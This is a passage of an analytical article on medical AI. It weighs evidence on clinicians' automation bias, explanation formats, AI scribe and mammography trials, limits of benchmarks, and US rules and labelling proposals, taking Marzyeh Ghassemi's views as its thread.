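The statistical evidence for a special effect of written explanations is moderate. The total swing between right and wrong advice was significantly larger with written explanations (34.5 points) than with a bare prediction (23.2 points, p = 0.032), but neither the extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.183) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.108) was significant on its own. The larger swing supports Ghassemi's view that explanations can increase deference.

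Zewe also reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's result is narrower. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. Among low-rated explanations, written ones swayed people more than heat maps or similar images, but only when the AI was right. The study did not find that people trusted poor written explanations significantly more than good ones.

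### Did physicians catch the errors?

The preprint reports almost no change in physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong, and Zewe writes that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". But this is a weak test of resilience, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of the 12 images each physician saw, or roughly 380 across the whole group. At 11.5%, the physicians would have diagnosed about 44 of those correctly without AI.

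The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were always right, to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced automation bias but did not remove it. In the emergency-call experiment, too, clinicians followed biased prescriptive advice about as much as non-experts did.

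Xu and colleagues used the medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. They counted participants as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. However, this measure can also count people who ignored the AI. A physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both images where the AI was wrong, and could then count as deferential. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential users performed worst without AI, because weaker performers are more likely to miss those images whether or not they follow the advice.

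Zewe also says that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". For physicians' first diagnosis, a bare prediction produced the largest gain, 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for written explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268 in the preprint's text and 0.205 in a table). Heat maps did best when physicians were credited for a correct answer anywhere among their three diagnoses, with a gain of 48.8 points compared with 45.0 for a bare prediction. Written explanations came last on both measures, though physicians who had them were better at knowing when they were right, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

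The physicians also had better advice than their model would normally have given. The model's balanced accuracy (average accuracy across the conditions) was only 48% on their four main diseases, but the researchers chose images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. The same model would probably help physicians much less in a clinic. Ghassemi's remark about very good models fits the mole task, where the model's balanced accuracy was 85%, close to the 83% that lay people saw.

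This also affects the study's result on fairness. With AI, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin shrank from 3.3 to 1.7 points among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians, but neither change was significant. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an 84% accurate tool also reduced the gap among primary care physicians, while a 47% accurate one widened it.

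### Who goes first?

Ghassemi connects automation bias to anchoring, the habit of giving too much weight to the first thing one learns. She told Zewe that designers of AI systems must account for this effect. The skin study tested it by varying when participants saw the AI's advice. Half made their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's advice first, then reconsidered each image with the advice hidden.

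Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, which was not significant. Among physicians with written explanations, it raised the share by 19 points. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in physicians' resilience. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. The measure of deference also has the flaw described above.

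Final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the AI's suggestion first and those who saw it second, among either lay people (p = 0.650) or physicians (p = 0.572). The preprint's abstract says that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but the main text reports only the rise in deference. Ghassemi's warning that "users can't recover" when the model is wrong is therefore stronger than these results support, although some people may have stuck with a wrong suggestion.

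Other research suggests the opposite about timing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Making people think first may protect them from bad advice but also make them less open to good advice.

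### When explanations help specialists

In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, who are independent of Ghassemi's group, explanations did help. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

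Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for a plain diagnosis. This casts some doubt on the idea in Zewe's article that AI should highlight other conditions for a user to consider, although the article's idea was for users to commit to a diagnosis first, which these radiologists did not have to do.

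Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, much less than with the list but no less than with a plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%). Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it no longer had a significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases on which all versions of GPT-4's advice were equally right or wrong.

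The two studies differ in ways that could explain their different results. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, whereas the primary care physicians were diagnosing skin diseases that they usually got wrong. GPT-4 also explained its own diagnosis, while GPT-4V justified another model's. Both models are old, and neither study shows how people respond to current ones, which people may trust more because they make fewer mistakes.

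In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists benefited a little from explanations. Balanced accuracy among the 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with AI support alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 showed no change.

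## What does she want developers, hospitals and regulators to do?

Rewording a model's advice or adding reasons to it doesn't change the model. Ghassemi also wants developers to change the data models learn from, hospitals to buy models for different purposes, and regulators to ask more of both.

### Training on good practice

Ghassemi told GBH that data showing a perfect doctor in a perfect health system would solve the problem, but that nobody is likely to have it. She said developers now train models to mimic what people did. She wants experts to go through medical records and mark where a clinician did the right thing. Developers could then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to push the model towards "ideal behavior, not just observed behavior".

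Her 2019 story about doctors who mistook pneumonia for drug withdrawal shows the difference. Suppose 100 such patients had pneumonia and the doctors gave antibiotics to 70. A model that copies the doctors learns to recommend antibiotics for patients like these about 70% of the time. Now suppose reviewers mark the 70 prescriptions as right and the 30 refusals as wrong. A model rewarded only for decisions the reviewers would approve does best by recommending antibiotics for all 100.

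This works only if the reviewers can tell that the other 30 had pneumonia. A doctor who assumed withdrawal may never have ordered an X-ray, so the record may contain little to contradict the assumption. Expert labels also wouldn't fix the example Ghassemi gave GBH, in which Black patients get X-rays later. Those X-rays already have the right diagnosis, so experts wouldn't change it, and the model would learn the same shortcut.

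She called the labelling "reasonably labor intensive" but gave no figure. The Boston X-ray collection her group often uses has 371,858 images. One expert spending a minute on each image would need about 6,200 hours, or about three years of full-time work. At ten minutes each, which is still quick for a whole medical record, the work would take about 30 years, and a second opinion on every case would double that. A developer could label a small sample instead, but it would contain few examples of rare conditions or small groups of patients.

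She also didn't say who would choose the doctors who review the medical records, or how to handle disagreements between them, which she had told Nadis can occur. Doctors from the hospital that produced the records may share the assumptions that the labels should correct. Developers could drop every case on which the reviewers disagree, but those are often the cases in which a clinician would most want help.

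Schmidt Sciences, which made Ghassemi an AI2050 fellow in 2024, says her project aims to remove biased or misleading information from data before training, and to build tools that monitor models as medical practice changes.

In February 2024 she discussed developers' duties with Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, the editor of the medical journal JAMA. According to a summary of JAMA's *AI Developers Should Understand the Risks of Deploying Their Clinical Tools*, she said that developers have a responsibility to the clinicians and patients their tools could affect. She wanted developers to make tools that work in different settings and populations, and to pay attention to how those tools present advice. Wallace (2024), in *"Healthy" Machine Learning Models Could Reduce Bias*, also noted from the interview that clinicians may rely too much on an algorithm even when they know it can be wrong. If so, a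 developer can't meet that responsibility just by warning users to check the output.

### AI scribes and what the trials measured

Ghassemi told GBH that hospitals choose which models to deploy mainly for "efficiency and money saving", not to give doctors better tools or more room to connect with patients. Her example was AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft a note for the doctor to correct. She thought the intention was very good, since notes are tedious, but said that the deployments that had measured clinical behaviour or patient outcomes "haven't shown any benefit".

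Randomised trials have found benefits for clinicians. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or work as usual for two months. Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX cut it by 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving on notes drafted by a scribe may have been larger. On a burnout and work-environment survey scored from 10 to 50, both scribe groups improved by nearly three points more than the control group. Physicians in both scribe groups also said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

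A smaller trial gave an AI scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves of 22, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and exhaustion decreased, with no loss of note quality. The diagnostic codes used for billing also became more accurate, but the gain in professional fulfilment was not significant.

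These results neither contradict nor confirm Ghassemi's remark, because she was talking about clinical behaviour and patient outcomes, while the researchers mostly measured clinicians' time and well-being. The benefit of AI scribes to patients remains unproven largely for lack of measurement. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) similarly criticises research on scribes for concentrating on efficiency and clinicians' experience instead of the quality of the output. Lukac and colleagues themselves called for longer studies of the quality, cost and experience of care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

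Her dismissal also undersells the burnout results, since an exhausted doctor has less to give patients. But it isn't clear why burnout falls. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes an observational study of more than 1,800 scribe users, who saved a modest amount of time and averaged half an extra patient visit per week. Rebecca Mishuris, its senior author, said that savings of that size were unlikely to explain the whole drop in burnout. The extra visits fit Ghassemi's suspicion that some of the saved time goes towards output, though the increase is small.

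### Breast cancer and endometriosis

Ghassemi would rather see hospitals use AI for tasks that people can't do or have proved bad at. Her leading example was detecting breast cancer before it causes symptoms. The evidence for this use is much stronger than for scribes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

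The percentages are easier to understand as numbers of women, so the table gives those numbers for every 100 cancers in the group without AI, assuming the two groups were the same size.

| | Found at screening | Found between screenings | Share found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 74 | 26 | 73.8% |
| Radiologists with AI | 95 | 23 | 80.5% |

With AI, screening therefore found about 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 18 would have been found at a later screening, so AI led to an earlier diagnosis, which is what Ghassemi hopes for. Others might never have made the woman ill, and finding those exposes her to treatment she didn't need. These figures don't show how many of the 18 were in each group, or whether fewer women died.

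The trial also tested something less ambitious than she described to GBH. AI helped radiologists do better at reading mammograms, a task they already perform, and did not have to find cancers that no radiologist could see. The trial does not fit her contrast between saving money and helping patients either, because interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, as the news service ecancer noted in January 2026. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) concludes instead that these systems do best where people are limited by the scale of the work rather than by their judgment. Screening, with its huge number of mostly normal images, fits that description at least as well as hers.

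She presented endometriosis, which often takes years to diagnose, as an opportunity, not a proven use. Her account of bias suggests it should also be one of the harder cases. If doctors recognise the disease late, records of its early stages will mostly list other diagnoses or none, and a model trained to reproduce them will learn to miss it too. Expert labels might help more here than with pneumonia, because a reviewer who knows the eventual diagnosis can mark the earlier visits when a doctor could have suspected it.

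### What should count as evidence before use?

Once developers have chosen the right task, they still need to show that a model can do it. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 ICML position paper by Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, with Ghassemi as last author, argues that benchmarks can't show this. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, and many systems with high scores on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. The paper recommends that developers use benchmarks only to pick candidates and justify deployment with prospective studies, which follow what happens once people start using a tool. It also argues that policymakers should reward developers for running these studies.

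The wording became stronger between versions. In the abstract under the original title, benchmarks "often" reveal very little about readiness, while under the later title, *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The later claim is easier to defend, because a score could be quite informative and still not be enough to justify using a tool in patient care. In September 2026, Salaudeen, Zhang, Ghassemi and two co-authors also published *Avoiding Common Failures in AI for Health and Medicine* in the journal Cell, according to Healthy ML.

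Microsoft researchers showed one way a high score can mislead in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They gave six models medical questions that came with images, then took the images away. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one benchmark, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on another. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, when guessing would give 20%. On a set of 40 questions, its accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7% when the researchers swapped in an image that made a different answer correct. These models are now more than a year old, and newer generations did better even on the harder tests, but a benchmark that a model can partly pass without the images is a poor measure of how well it reads them.

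Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that benchmarks are necessary but insufficient. They attribute the problems less to bad design than to unstated assumptions, such as that a patient will describe every symptom in one clear message. They analysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, in which language models identified medical conditions far better alone than when members of the public used them.

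| How the model was used | Correct condition identified | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete case written by doctors | 95% | |
| Single message written by a patient | 83% | 12 |
| Conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 |
| People used the model, then decided for themselves | 34% | 30 |

A better benchmark could measure the first two drops, which total 31 points, because they depend only on what people type and how the model replies. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the answer, which only a study of real users can measure. In the trial, people with a model did no better than people without one.

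Raman and colleagues got the last figure by subtraction, so it includes any other differences between the trial and the simulated conversations. They warn that the split may not hold for other studies. They propose that benchmark designers publish a card stating who wrote the questions, whether the model gets all the facts at once, and who makes the final decision. A hospital could then see which of those conditions hold for its own patients and test the rest in stages. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) had made a related argument at ICML, that researchers can and should check whether a medical benchmark measures the real task it is meant to represent.

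Both camps want studies with real users before deployment, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Raman and colleagues expect more from improved benchmarks, while Ghassemi's group wants to limit what any score can be used to justify. For now, her group's warning seems more urgent. According to Stanford Medicine, a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

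Prospective studies are slow. Lukac and colleagues finished their two-month scribe trial in January 2025, and the results came out that November. Developers can replace a model several times in that period, and someone then has to decide whether the old result still applies. Cards and staged tests would help with that decision.

### Anti-discrimination rules for older risk scores

Many of the formulas doctors use are not AI. A clinical risk score, for example, may combine a few facts, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate a patient's risk. About 65% of US physicians use such tools every month, and no regulator oversees the scores, according to MIT News' *AI in health should be regulated, but don't forget about the algorithms* (2024), which covers a commentary by Ghassemi and her colleagues in NEJM AI.

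In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule extended the ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI. Ghassemi called it "an important step forward" and said it should lead to fairer versions of the non-AI tools already in use. Isaac Kohane, the editor of NEJM AI, agreed that simple scores should meet the same standards as AI if they affect decisions, because they too are only as good as the data and variables behind them.

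Her position is consistent, since a biased formula can harm a patient as much as a biased network can. But checking the formula alone would have missed much of the harm in her 2019 pneumonia story, which came from the doctors, not the score. Maia Hightower, a co-author of the commentary, also said it is a practical problem that such tools are scattered throughout electronic records.

In October 2025 a federal court struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but the other provisions remain in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026). HHS (2026) also described the core protections as still in effect. Hospitals, which had to comply with the rule by 1 May 2025, therefore still have to avoid racial discrimination through these tools. However, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had taken down several online compliance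 resources and gone through a major reorganisation, which left its plans for enforcement unclear.

### Labels like those on prescription drugs

Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed in September 2024 that medical AI should carry a label modelled on the ones the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for prescription drugs. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2024), Ghassemi said the label should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because doctors' practices change, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and place matters because models tend to do worse when they are used somewhere new. Manner matters most for generative models, which can do many jobs. A developer might test one for turning clinical notes into billing codes and disclose that it overbills for certain conditions. A hospital could still use the same model to decide who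 sees a specialist, so the label should list unapproved uses as well as approved ones.

Developers and the hospitals deploying the model would write the first version of the label, and somebody, perhaps an agency within HHS, would check its claims before the model is used. Ghassemi expects labels to change how developers work. She said that if she knew she would have to disclose whose data she had trained a model on, she would not want to admit that they were all male chatbot users.

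A label would tell a hospital where a model comes from, but not how it will perform on that hospital's patients. Her group's research showed that a model can be fair at one hospital and unfair at the next, so a label with accurate figures could still mislead a buyer. With drugs, regulators also collect reports of harm after the product goes on sale, and Ghassemi complained that models often don't get this monitoring. In an earlier paper, she and her colleagues suggested borrowing two practices from aviation: training doctors to use AI as thoroughly as airlines train pilots, and encouraging reports of unsafe tools through limited immunity, which lets pilots keep their licences after doing something unsafe, as MIT IMES's *Stratospheric safety standards* (2024) explains. They also wanted a safety board to investigate when AI harms a patient and to publish its findings, according to HealthExec's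 *3 strategies healthcare can copy from aviation to refine medical AI*.

The United States already had something close to her label when she proposed it. A rule that HHS finalized in late 2023 required developers of certified electronic health records to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data, fairness tests, outside validation and maintenance schedule. In January 2026 HHS proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop the requirement because nobody had shown that it was clinically useful. Michael Craige, the head of a company called Precoh, replied in a Regulatory Review opinion piece, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), that the disclosures were mainly for the people who buy and audit software for hospitals, not for doctors at the bedside. Without them, each hospital would have to investigate every product itself. HTI-5 was still not final in August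 2026.

The FDA also relaxed its medical device requirements for decision support tools on 6 January 2026, as Goodman and Morgan (2026) describe in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. Many of the generative assistants now entering hospitals fall outside the FDA's authority, according to The Regulatory Review, so the disclosures that HHS wants to drop matter most for those tools.
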